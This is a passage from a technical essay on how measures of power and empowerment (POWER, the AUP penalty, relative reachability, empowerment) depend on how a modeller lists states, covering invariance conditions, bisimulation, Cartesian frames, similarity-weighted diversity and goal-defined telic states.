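The case for requiring invariance is clearest for consistent renaming. If every state gets a new name, and its rewards, readings and goals move to that name, nothing in the world has changed. The requirement should not extend to swapping the names of goals while outcomes keep theirs, because a person may then get the wrong outcome every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no statistic that stays the same under such a swap can give a lower bound on people's ability to attain their goals.

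A duplicate action, such as a second button wired exactly like the first, gives an ideal agent no new ability, but it can change how often people succeed, because they make mistakes. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to press each button that leads to the outcome they want as each button that doesn't. With one button for y and one for z, they succeed nine times in ten, and Heitzig and Potham's score (with $\zeta = 2$) is 0.70 bits. A second button for y raises the success rate for y to 18 in 19 but lowers it for z to 9 in 11, and the score falls to 0.65 bits. A measure of people's power should reflect this effect.

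Renaming the actions separately in each state is a bigger change. In the earlier example, where a lift leads at random to one of two rooms with swapped buttons, this renaming raises the lift's empowerment but not its POWER. That partly supports the complaint by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded. The complaint applies only when chance is involved, because in a deterministic world the agent can plan any path in advance, whatever the buttons are called.

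Adding states that the agent can never reach should not matter either, and Heitzig and Potham require this for goals. Relative reachability violates this requirement because its formula divides by the number of listed states. If a modeller adds three sealed rooms to the building's three final outcomes, the penalty for entering L halves, from 2/3 to 1/3. One could defend this by treating power as a share of the world, so that an islander has less of it in a larger world, but the modeller would then have to list the whole world at a uniform level of detail.

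A measure should arguably ignore irrelevant noise and extra copies of an outcome, because neither gives anyone a choice worth having. But these two invariances make sense only relative to a set of goals, which determine what noise is irrelevant and which outcomes count as copies. For example, a red car and a blue car may be copies to a commuter but not to a getaway driver.

Adding the time to the state should not change a score if neither the dynamics nor anyone's goals depend on the time. The score should still reflect how many steps remain, because an agent with one step left can usually do less than an agent with ten.

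Measuring a loudspeaker's frequencies in octaves instead of hertz does not change the loudspeaker. The best argument for octaves is that people hear pitch roughly that way, which is a fact about what differences in frequency matter. The modeller should state that fact as a length scale for the rewards or a precision for the sensor, and can then use any coordinates.

Merging bisimilar states under a fixed labelling covers several of these cases at once, including copies that share a label, noise that predicts no label, and a clock that affects nothing. But it is a strong requirement. Suppose one town has a single bridge to the mainland, another has ten, and no bridge in the model can fail. If all the bridges share a label, the towns are bisimilar, so a score with this invariance can't favour the town with ten. An engineer who suspects that the model is incomplete would want the score to favour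 that town. It is better to add bridge failures to the model than to drop the invariance. If each bridge closes independently one day in ten, the first town is cut off one day in ten and the second town is cut off one day in ten billion, so the towns are no longer bisimilar.

### Three conditions that conflict

Consider three modest conditions on a score:

1. Models that differ only in names get the same score.
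2. Adding a different outcome to the ones a state offers raises its score.
3. Adding a copy of an outcome does not.

No score computed from bare states can meet all three. Let $m(y,z)$ be the score of a room with two exits, one to the permanent outcome y and one to the permanent outcome z, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be copies of x. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
m(y,z) &> m(y) && \text{because } z \text{ is a different outcome,}\\
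m(x_1,x_2) &= m(x_1) && \text{because } x_2 \text{ is a copy,}\\
m(y,z) &= m(x_1,x_2) \ \text{ and } \ m(y) = m(x_1) && \text{because only the names differ.}
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting the last line into the first gives $m(x_1,x_2) > m(x_1)$, which contradicts the second.

The model specifies only that each exit leads to a permanent state, so no formula applied to the model can determine whether the two permanent states represent two medicines or two coat pegs.

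A larger model sometimes contains the missing fact, since real alternatives usually lead to different futures, but its structure is an unreliable guide in both directions. Two medicines may be real alternatives yet have identical futures in the model because both are final choices. Two equivalent pegs may differ in structure because one is by the door and the other is three steps further in.

Replacing the score with a ranking doesn't help either. Comparing a room that offers y and z with a room that offers only y has the same structure as comparing a room with two pegs with a room with one, so a ranking that doesn't depend on names must order the rooms the same way in both cases.

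### Counting the copies

Otto describes bisimulation as a game, which makes the choices easier to see. A challenger moves from one of two states to a next state, and a defender must move from the other state to a next state with the same label. The two states are bisimilar if the defender can keep answering forever. In a counting version, the challenger picks a set of next states, and the defender must answer with a set of the same size whose members match.

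Without labels, the defender wins the plain game between a room with one permanent outcome and a room with two, so extra outcomes make no difference. The counting game without labels distinguishes one outcome from two, but two pegs are still equivalent to two medicines. With labels, the plain game distinguishes the two medicines from each other, while the two pegs are equivalent.

Turner and colleagues take the states as given and, under an IID prior, in effect count copies of a state as separate options. Anyone who computes empowerment over the full state does the same. Economists who study freedom of choice have instead derived counting from axioms. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (2016, first published in 1990), Pattanaik and Xu prove that three plausible axioms imply ranking sets by the number of options they contain. The axioms are that all sets with a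 single option rank equally, two options rank above either one alone, and adding the same new option to two sets preserves their order.

The axioms rank having only a train and having only a blue car equally. Adding a red car to both keeps them equal, so "train or red car" ranks equally with "blue car or red car". Repeating such steps leads to ranking all sets by the number of options they contain. Bervoets and Gravel (2006) use these vehicles in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* to object that a choice between two colours of car does not offer the same freedom as a choice between a car and a train.

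Tarsney counts copies because of an assumption called regularity, under which every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume has positive probability. The functions that value two pegs exactly equally have zero volume, so some probability must go to agents that prefer one peg. This makes a room with both pegs strictly more powerful than a room with one. Thorstad's Dreamland shows a problem with counting this way, since a designer could make shutdown attractive by adding more sheep to count.

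Counting states is easier to defend when everyone uses the same list of states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires comparisons of empowerment across systems to report the coarse-graining or noise model and hold it fixed. It uses empowerment over sensor observations by default and asks researchers to flag any figure computed from a simulator's full state.

Carter (2004) suggests that the dispute over similar options comes partly from not distinguishing freedom from freedom of choice. A modeller could similarly report separately how many things the agent controls in the storeroom and how many different outcomes it can choose.

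### Giving up strict increase

With bare states, dropping the second condition leaves a measure unable to distinguish a room with one permanent outcome from a room with many. The third condition requires a room with any number of copies to score the same as a room with one, and the first then requires the same for any number of permanent outcomes, whatever they are. The same loss occurs when a modeller merges states without labels.

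With information about similarity, less has to be given up. Bervoets and Gravel give axioms that are satisfied only by ranking sets of options according to how dissimilar their two most dissimilar members are. If every two pegs are more alike than y and z are, room L never ranks above R under this rule, however many pegs it has. (A second peg still raises L's rank, because Bervoets and Gravel assume that any two distinct objects differ at least a little.) But the other options in a set don't affect its rank. In their example, a choice between walking and taking the train is as diverse as a choice among walking, cycling, driving and taking the train, which they concede is somewhat counterintuitive.

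Strict increase also has a problem unrelated to copies. Potoms and Lauwers imagine someone with twelve equally good options who gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. They quote Pattanaik and Xu, who thought that even libertarians would not normally call this an increase in freedom. Beheading is a different outcome from the other twelve, so giving it its own label doesn't solve the problem. The modeller also needs to know that nobody wants it. Under an IID prior, beheading is as likely to be wanted as any other outcome, so adding it raises POWER from 12/13 to 13/14.

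### Adding labels or similarities

Labels allow a score to meet all three conditions, because a room with two medicines and a room with two pegs then differ in more than names. The score depends only on the pattern of shared labels, not on the words used. Krakovna's criterion uses the true reward as the label, and a lifted prior has the same effect because it gives copies the same reward. Heitzig and Potham's goals also work as labels if each goal contains all the copies of an outcome. Dropping the first condition instead has much the same effect, since a score that depends on an outcome's name uses that name as a label.

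The notation that put Heitzig and Potham off axioms on model refinement is manageable in the case of splitting states. Such an axiom would need a second model, a map $f$ from its states to the original ones, and matching behaviour for everyone in it. It would also need a rule that turns each goal $g$ into the set $f^{-1}(g)$ of all the finer states that belong to it. The axiom itself is then short:

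$$C_{f^{-1}(g)}(s) = C_g\big(f(s)\big).$$

The capability formula satisfies this invariance if, for a person pursuing $g$, the finer versions of a state have the same probabilities of moving into each group. The proof is the same step-by-step argument as for lifted priors. Splitting every time step in two, however, makes the discount apply twice as often, so the modeller has to replace $\gamma_h$ with its square root.

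Labels treat any two outcomes as either the same or different. Degrees of similarity avoid this but require more information. A numerical distance requires statements such as "a chimpanzee and a bee are exactly twice as dissimilar as a trout and a salmon", and Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree on that. There may also be conflicts between requirements. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways to make a ranking of freedom depend on the diversity of the options, and each led to an impossibility result. These rankings do not refer to preferences, so the results do not directly rule out a measure such as POWER, which averages over goals.

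### Leaving some pairs unranked

Another option is to rank one position above another only if its set of futures contains the other's, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* does. The paper's example of a pair this leaves unranked is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

This ordering passes the splitting test when applied to lotteries over final outcomes. If a modeller splits an outcome throughout the model, merging the copies turns every new lottery back into an old one. One room's set of lotteries therefore contains another's after the split exactly when it did before. For example, rooms L and R stay unranked however many pegs the storeroom has. But the ordering violates the third condition, because within a single model it ranks a room with two pegs above a room with one of them.

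The drawback is that most pairs of options can't be ranked. Tarsney proves that, without information about agents' goals, no notion of power that random agents tend to pursue can rank every pair. Broader orderings rank more pairs, but splitting an outcome into copies can change their rankings. For example, if outcomes may swap names, R ranks above L in the original building but below L once x has three copies.

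A stricter ordering of Tarsney's also depends on the choice of states, but in a different way. It requires the more powerful position to allow a small shift of probability in every direction from any lottery the other offers. If the model includes a faulty lamp that is on half the time, no agent can shift probability from "lamp on" to "lamp off", so no position ranks above any other.

A measure can avoid a prior over goals and still depend on which states and actions the model lists. The futures in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* record actions as well as states, so even adding a duplicate button enlarges the set of futures.

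### How the four measures compare

A modeller can require invariance under consistent renaming without first fixing a labelling, but needs one for most of the other changes. Once the labelling is fixed, invariance under merging bisimilar states covers the copies, the noise and the clock. The table gives the condition under which each measure passes, assuming an ideal agent. For the two penalties, renaming must also keep the no-op as the action that does nothing.

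| Change to the model | Empowerment | POWER and the AUP penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename everything consistently | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Add a duplicate action | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rename actions separately in each state | Pass if the world is deterministic or the agent can react to what it sees | Pass | Pass |
| Add unreachable states | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Add irrelevant noise (random copies) | Pass | Pass if the copies share a reward | Pass if the copies form one target |
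| Add selectable copies | Pass if the sensor can't tell them apart | Pass if the copies share a reward | Pass if the copies form one target |
| Add a clock | Pass if the reading comes after a fixed number of steps | Pass if rewards don't depend on the time | Pass if the average covers only states still to come |
| Change coordinates | Pass if the noise and the limit on actions are converted too | Pass if distances between rewards carry over | Pass if the cells and weights carry over |
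| Merge bisimilar states with the same label | Pass if the sensor reports only labels | Pass if rewards depend only on labels | Pass if the targets are labels |

The usual defaults (a full-state sensor, an IID prior and single states as targets) violate most of these conditions. A modeller who keeps these defaults can rely only on the entries marked "Pass" without a condition.

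## Building a measure without a given state space

A bare list of states doesn't show which outcomes are duplicates, so several research programmes start instead from what an agent observes, what its options can bring about, how similar the outcomes are, or what somebody wants. Each starting point removes some of the modeller's decisions but leaves at least one.

### Grouping histories by what they predict

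Computational mechanics builds states from the history of an agent or observer, meaning everything that has happened to it so far. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, group two histories together if they lead to the same predictions, and call the groups causal states. Earlier tosses of a coin don't help predict the next one, so all histories form one causal state. A signal that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, one for each possible next symbol. Among all groupings that predict equally well, grouping by causal states stores the least information about the past.

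For an agent that acts, the predictions must agree under every future course of action. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong together if

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid h, a_1,\dots,a_n) = P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid h', a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

for every sequence of future actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and observations $o_1,\dots,o_n$, however long. The resulting model is an ε-transducer. Reinforcement learning researchers call the same construction a predictive state representation. Rosas and colleagues connect it to bisimulation: if a modeller takes complete histories as the states and merges those that behave alike, the result is the ε-transducer.

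This corrects the distortion that a complete log of actions introduced in the building example. Suppose both buttons in room L lead to the storeroom, and the agent sees only "storeroom" from then on. The green-button and red-button histories predict the same observations, so they merge. The two histories that lead from R to y and z stay separate. With an IID prior over the merged states, L has a POWER of 1/2 and R has 2/3, as on the original list.

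Copies disappear in the same way if no observation distinguishes them. For example, the construction ignores which of two coat pegs holds the key if the probabilities of future observations are the same for both pegs under every plan. It also drops some details that the agent sees, such as whether a lamp is on, if the lamp goes on or off at random at every step.

Other visible details remain:

| What the agent sees in outcome y | Causal states for y |
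|---|---|
| A lamp that changes at random at every step | 1 |
| A lamp that chance sets once, on arrival | 2 |
| A lamp that alternates between on and off | 2 |
| A clock that never repeats a reading | One for each reading |

The second row covers random copies. If both y and z have such a lamp, an IID prior over causal states lowers the POWER of R to 37/60, just as it did on the hand-written list. The modeller no longer chooses the states but still chooses the observations.

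A less detailed sensor doesn't even guarantee a shorter list. Suppose a machine is either sound or worn. At each step, a sound machine becomes worn with probability 1/2, and a worn one breaks down with probability 1/2, after which an engineer restores it. An agent that sees the machine's condition as well as its breakdowns needs only two causal states. If the agent sees only the breakdowns, it has to work out how likely the machine is to be worn. When that probability is $b$, another quiet step changes it to

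$$\frac{\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12(1-b)}{1-\tfrac12 b} = \frac{1}{2-b}.$$

The probability is 0 after a repair, then rises to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each value gives a different chance of a breakdown, so there are infinitely many causal states. An IID prior over them would assign a separate reward to every length of time since the last repair, treating differences in the agent's knowledge as differences in its preferences.

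The model with two hidden conditions produces the same breakdowns with far fewer states. The ε-transducer is the smallest model only among predictive ones, whose current state contains no information about the future beyond what the history contains. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging states that behave alike reduces every predictive model to the ε-transducer. Without that restriction, merging can stop at different models that are not the smallest possible. A modeller can always find a minimal model by allowing negative "probabilities", but nobody can simulate a path through its states, and it is hard to see what a reward for such a state would mean.

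### Agents as tables of options

Cartesian frames describe an agent without inputs, outputs or a sequence of states. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible environments and a rule that turns each pair into a possible world, $a \cdot e$. A finite frame is a table. If room R contains a lamp that the agent can't control, its table is:

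| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Take the exit to y | y, lit | y, dark |
| Take the exit to z | z, lit | z, dark |

If the modeller leaves the lamp out of the worlds, both columns contain y and z, so they are duplicates. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns from each leaves the same table, apart from the row and column names. A second button with the same effects as the first therefore makes no difference, because it only adds a duplicate row, and neither does an irrelevant variable in the environment, which only adds duplicate columns.

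In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent may or may not ask for chocolate, and the kitchen has apples or oranges, with or without chocolate. If the worlds record the snack, the table has four different columns. If they record only how much the agent enjoys it, and the agent likes both fruits equally, the table shrinks to two columns, one for kitchens with chocolate and one for kitchens without.

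Several facts about control survive these deletions. An agent can ensure a set of worlds $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, whatever the environment does:

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S : \exists a\ \forall e\;\; a\cdot e \in S\}.$$

The agent can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$, and it controls $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it. Deleting a duplicate row leaves another row with the same contents, and deleting a duplicate column removes no world from any row, so neither changes what the agent can ensure, prevent or control. Garrabrant (2020) proves this in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, along with the same result for what the agent can observe. In this framework, the agent can observe $S$ if it can follow every plan of the form "if $S$, act like this row, and otherwise like that one".

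Frames also allow a comparison of two agents without counting. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway and then discovers a country road. The new table contains every row of the old one, so the driver can still ensure everything they could ensure before. Like the ordering by sets of futures, this comparison does not rank rooms L and R against each other.

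A modeller could get a number by counting the sets of worlds that the agent controls in a room's table. This score is an illustration and not part of Garrabrant's theory. In room R the agent controls two sets, "y" and "z". In room L it controls none, because it can't prevent x.

| Version of the building | Sets controlled in L | Sets controlled in R |
|---|---|---|
| Original outcomes | 0 | 2 |
| Lamps recorded in y and z | 0 | 2 |
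| Three pegs recorded in x | 6 | 2 |
| Exits of R can misfire | 0 | 0 |

The lamps change nothing, because the agent controls "y, lit or dark" but not "y, lit". The pegs still reverse the ranking, since the agent controls every set that contains some of the three pegs but not all. Biextensional equivalence removes duplicate options, and two pegs are duplicates only if the worlds are described without the pegs.

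The last row shows a different weakness. Frames have no probabilities, so an exit that misfires one time in a million counts the same as one that misfires half the time. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has a similar example, in which an agent controls whether it carries an umbrella until the modeller adds a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing. The modeller can delete the column by assuming the meteor won't strike, but deleting columns for unlikely events requires choosing how unlikely an event must be to be ignored. Garrabrant and his co-authors list adding probabilities as future work.

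Suppose a frame can use either a detailed set of worlds or a coarse one, and both sets can express some property, such as "the key is in the storeroom". *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later essay in the same series, shows that the agent controls the property in one description exactly when it controls it in the other. So a score that counts control over a fixed list of such properties doesn't change when the modeller adds detail.

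What the agent can observe is less stable. In the essay's example, a computer receives a number and has to say whether the number is prime. The computer can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or give a fixed answer and stay cool. If the worlds leave out temperature, the computer can observe whether the number is prime, because it has a row that acts like "say prime" for primes and like "say not prime" for other numbers. If the worlds include temperature, the same computer has no row that does this while staying cool, so whether the number is prime no longer counts as observable.

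The set of possible worlds therefore remains a choice. *Category-theory-first approaches* notes that the framework basically assumes such a set. *Biextensional Equivalence* presents this dependence as an advantage, since it lets a modeller care less about how to list options and environments and more about differences between worlds. In one of its examples, an agent thinks about red or green while deciding whether to go for a walk. The agent has four different options if the worlds record the thought and two if they don't. Frames avoid the conflict between ignoring names, ignoring copies and rewarding real alternatives by using the contents of their cells as labels.

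### Counting similar outcomes as less than two

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, because ten kinds of grass make a less varied meadow than ten very different plants. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold introduced measures of diversity that take similarity into account. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, describe a community by the share $p_i$ of each species and a matrix $Z$, in which $Z_{ij}$ runs from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical species. The diversity is

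$${}^qD^Z(p) = \Big(\sum_{i} p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the sum covers the species present. The term $(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}p_j$ is the average similarity between species $i$ and a randomly chosen individual, so it is high for species that have many close relatives around them. The number $q$ sets how little weight rare species get, and limits define the cases $q=1$ and $q=\infty$. A community of $n$ equally common and completely unlike species has a diversity of $n$ for every $q$.

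Splitting a species into identical ones changes nothing. Suppose a species with share $p_i$ becomes two, with shares $p_i'$ and $p_i''$ that add up to $p_i$. Both have similarity 1 to each other and the same similarities as before to everything else, so $(Zp)_i$ stays the same for every species. The old term in the sum becomes two terms with the same total:

$$p_i'\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1} + p_i''\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1} = p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}.$$

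A modeller can measure options by replacing species with the outcomes an agent can reliably select, then choosing the shares that maximize diversity. Empowerment similarly maximizes over mixes of actions. Leinster and Meckes prove that the maximum diversity is the same for every $q$ and that one set of shares reaches it for every $q$, so the modeller doesn't have to choose $q$.

Take a choice among a blue car, a red car and a train. Let the two cars have a similarity of 0.9 and the train a similarity of 0 to both. In cases like this one, the maximum comes from solving $Zw = \mathbf{1}$, where every entry of $\mathbf{1}$ is 1, and adding up the weights $w$. (The method applies when $Z$ is positive semidefinite and no weight is negative.) The equations for the cars are

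$$w_{\text{blue}} + 0.9\,w_{\text{red}} = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{red}} = 1,$$

so each car has a weight of $1/1.9 \approx 0.526$, and the train has a weight of 1. The total is about 2.05 effective options, or 1.04 bits, whereas counting all three fully would give 1.58 bits. Dividing each weight by the total gives the best shares, about 26% for each car and 49% for the train.

Economists' rankings of freedom of choice treat the same vehicles differently:

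| Options | Number of options (Pattanaik and Xu) | Rank by most dissimilar pair (Bervoets and Gravel) | Maximum diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue car, red car | 2 | Lowest | 1.05 |
| Blue car, train | 2 | Joint highest | 2 |
| Blue car, red car, train | 3 | Joint highest | 2.05 |

Only maximum diversity gives the second car partial credit when a train is available. To do so, it has to violate Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that adding the same option to two tied sets preserves the tie. A train alone and a blue car alone both score 1, but adding a red car raises the first score to 2 and the second only to 1.05.

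Adding an option never lowers the maximum diversity, because the best mix can give the new option a share of zero. Some options don't raise it either. In one of Leinster and Meckes's examples, the middle species of three has similarity 1 to each of the other two, which have similarity 0 to each other. The maximum diversity is 2, and the best mix leaves out the middle species.

In the building, suppose any two of $k$ coat pegs have similarity $s$. By the same method, the pegs count as

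$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)s}$$

outcomes. As $k$ grows, this rises towards $1/s$ but never reaches it. At a similarity of 0.9, even a million pegs count as fewer than 1.12 outcomes, so L stays far behind R, which has 2. Correlated reward priors discounted similar pegs too, but there 17 pegs with a correlation of 0.9 were enough to put L ahead. Under maximum diversity, no number of pegs is enough once the similarity is at least 1/2.

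The smooth rail also gets a finite score. Suppose two positions have similarity 1 if they are at most 30 centimetres apart and 0 otherwise. Leinster and Meckes prove that when all similarities are 0 or 1, maximum diversity is the size of the largest set of mutually dissimilar items. A one-metre rail has room for four mutually dissimilar positions, so L scores 2 bits. The score is the same with a hook at every centimetre or every millimetre.

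Diversity alone doesn't distinguish choice from chance. A room whose only exit leads at random to y or z has two unlike results, though the agent controls neither. One way to correct this is to compare the average similarity of two results of the same action with the average similarity of any two results:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,p_a^{\mathsf T} Z\, p_a \;-\; \bar p^{\,\mathsf T} Z\, \bar p ,$$

where $p_a$ is the distribution of results after action $a$ and $\bar p$ is the overall distribution. If $Z$ is positive semidefinite, the difference is never negative. It is 0 for the room with the random exit and 1/2 for room R when the agent uses both exits equally often. Faulty lamps leave it at 1/2 if lit and dark versions of a room have similarity 1, but halve it to 1/4 if they have similarity 0.

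The similarity matrix remains the modeller's choice. The book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) makes no assumption about how to measure similarity, and mentions genes, evolutionary history and function as possible bases. Changing the similarity between the two cars from 0 to 1 lowers the effective number of vehicles from 3 to 2. For species, there are at least agreed sources of data on similarity, such as DNA. For a person choosing between outcomes, the modeller needs to know what the person would accept as a substitute, which again requires asking about the person's goals.

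### States defined by a goal

Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, derive the states from a goal instead of choosing the states first. They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions. Each way of behaving leads to a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal ranks these distributions. Distributions that rank equally form one "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

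The goal in their maze example is to reach the exit. Two ways of behaving belong to the same telic state if they have the same probability of success, even if one goes left and the other goes right. For someone in the building whose goal is to end in y, there is one telic state for each probability of ending there. An agent in R can reach every telic state from 0 to 1, or only those from 0.1 to 0.9 if R's exits misfire one time in ten. An agent in L can reach only 0. Extra pegs, lamps, clocks and logs make no difference, because the goal doesn't depend on them.

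Exact equality is too strict for noisy data, so Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equivalent if their probabilities of success differ by at most a sensitivity $\epsilon$. This rule doesn't always produce separate groups. At a sensitivity of 0.1, a success rate of 0.58 is equivalent to both 0.50 and 0.66, but those two are not equivalent to each other. Their navigation example avoids this problem by using fixed boundaries. The goal is for an agent on a line to end in a region on the right and avoid one on the left. The agent's ways of behaving fall into three groups: those that favour the right by at least 0.1, those that favour the left by at least 0.1, and the rest. As with the cells of a grid, though, the result depends on where the boundaries lie.

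The sensitivity also affects what the agent can reach. Amir and colleagues limit how far an agent can change its habits in one step. With a coarse grouping, the next telic state may be too far away, and their algorithm then inserts an intermediate one. Which grouping is good for learning therefore depends on the learner's limits, which is a reason not to reuse that grouping unchanged to measure the agent's power.

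Someone still has to choose the goal, and a measure of power usually has to cover many goals. Keeping every distinction that any of them needs would again produce a very long list. A shared representation could be smaller only if the goals needed many of the same distinctions.

### Could many goals agree on one representation?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many kinds of agents will learn to use the same concepts to reason about the world. If it is true, modellers might be able to discover a standard list of states. A simple way to study the hypothesis is to give an agent a limited memory. The agent observes its situation, stores one of a few messages, and later chooses an action from the message alone. Different goals agree to the extent that the same way of sorting situations into messages works best for them.

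Take the panel with two switches, where the wiring determines which switch lights the red lamp and which lights the blue one. Let the carpet be green or brown, so that there are four equally likely situations, and let the agent store one of two messages. Someone who wants a particular colour of lamp has these chances of getting it:

| What the message reports | Chance of the wanted colour |
|---|---|
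| The wiring | 1 |
| Whether the agent is in one particular situation of the four | 3/4 |
| The carpet | 1/2 |

People who want red light and people who want blue light both do best with the message about the wiring. The carpet is irrelevant to both because it has no effect on which switch lights which lamp, so nobody had to declare it irrelevant. But someone who has to choose a chair to match the carpet does best with the message about the carpet, so people agree on the best message only while all their goals are about lamps.

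No single way of sorting situations into messages is best for all possible goals. For any sorting, one can invent a goal that it suits best by assigning a different action to each group and rewarding the agent for taking the action assigned to the current situation's group. Counting the goals that favour each sorting doesn't help if the rewards for each pair of situation and action are independent and identically distributed (IID) and all situations are equally likely. Renaming the situations then turns the goals that favour one sorting into equally many goals that favour any other with the same group sizes, so an IID prior can't single out a representation. Agreement has to come from the structure of the world, as with the wiring, or from the goals that people actually have.

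Agents with the same goal may do best with different representations if their memory sizes differ. Suppose a room has one of six equally spaced temperatures, all equally likely, and an agent must set a heater to match, with a loss equal to the square of the error. If the agent can store only two messages, the best sorting separates the three lowest temperatures from the three highest. With three messages, the best sorting uses pairs, and the middle pair contains one temperature from each of the earlier groups. The agent with more memory therefore can't get its best representation by adding detail to the other agent's, so a modeller who wanted to adopt a shared set of states would first have to choose a memory size.

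To find evidence for a single representation, researchers would need to specify the goals without using the states they hope to find, since goals written in terms of rooms will favour rooms. They would then have to show that the same sorting loses little for nearly all the goals, and that sortings for larger memories refine those for smaller ones. The result should also hold when the low-level situations are split into copies. One possible experiment would train many agents on different goals in one environment and test how well each could do its task with another's representation. A useful control would give each low-level situation an independent random reward. If representations converged there too, the cause would probably be the training method rather than the goals.

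Even if such an experiment succeeded, a power score would still have two problems. First, a representation that suits 99 goals in 100 may leave out whether a building has a ramp, which matters a great deal to the person with the remaining goal. Second, the information people need to choose actions for many goals differs from the outcomes they want. Everyone at the panel needs to know how a room is wired, but hardly anyone prefers one kind of wiring to the other.
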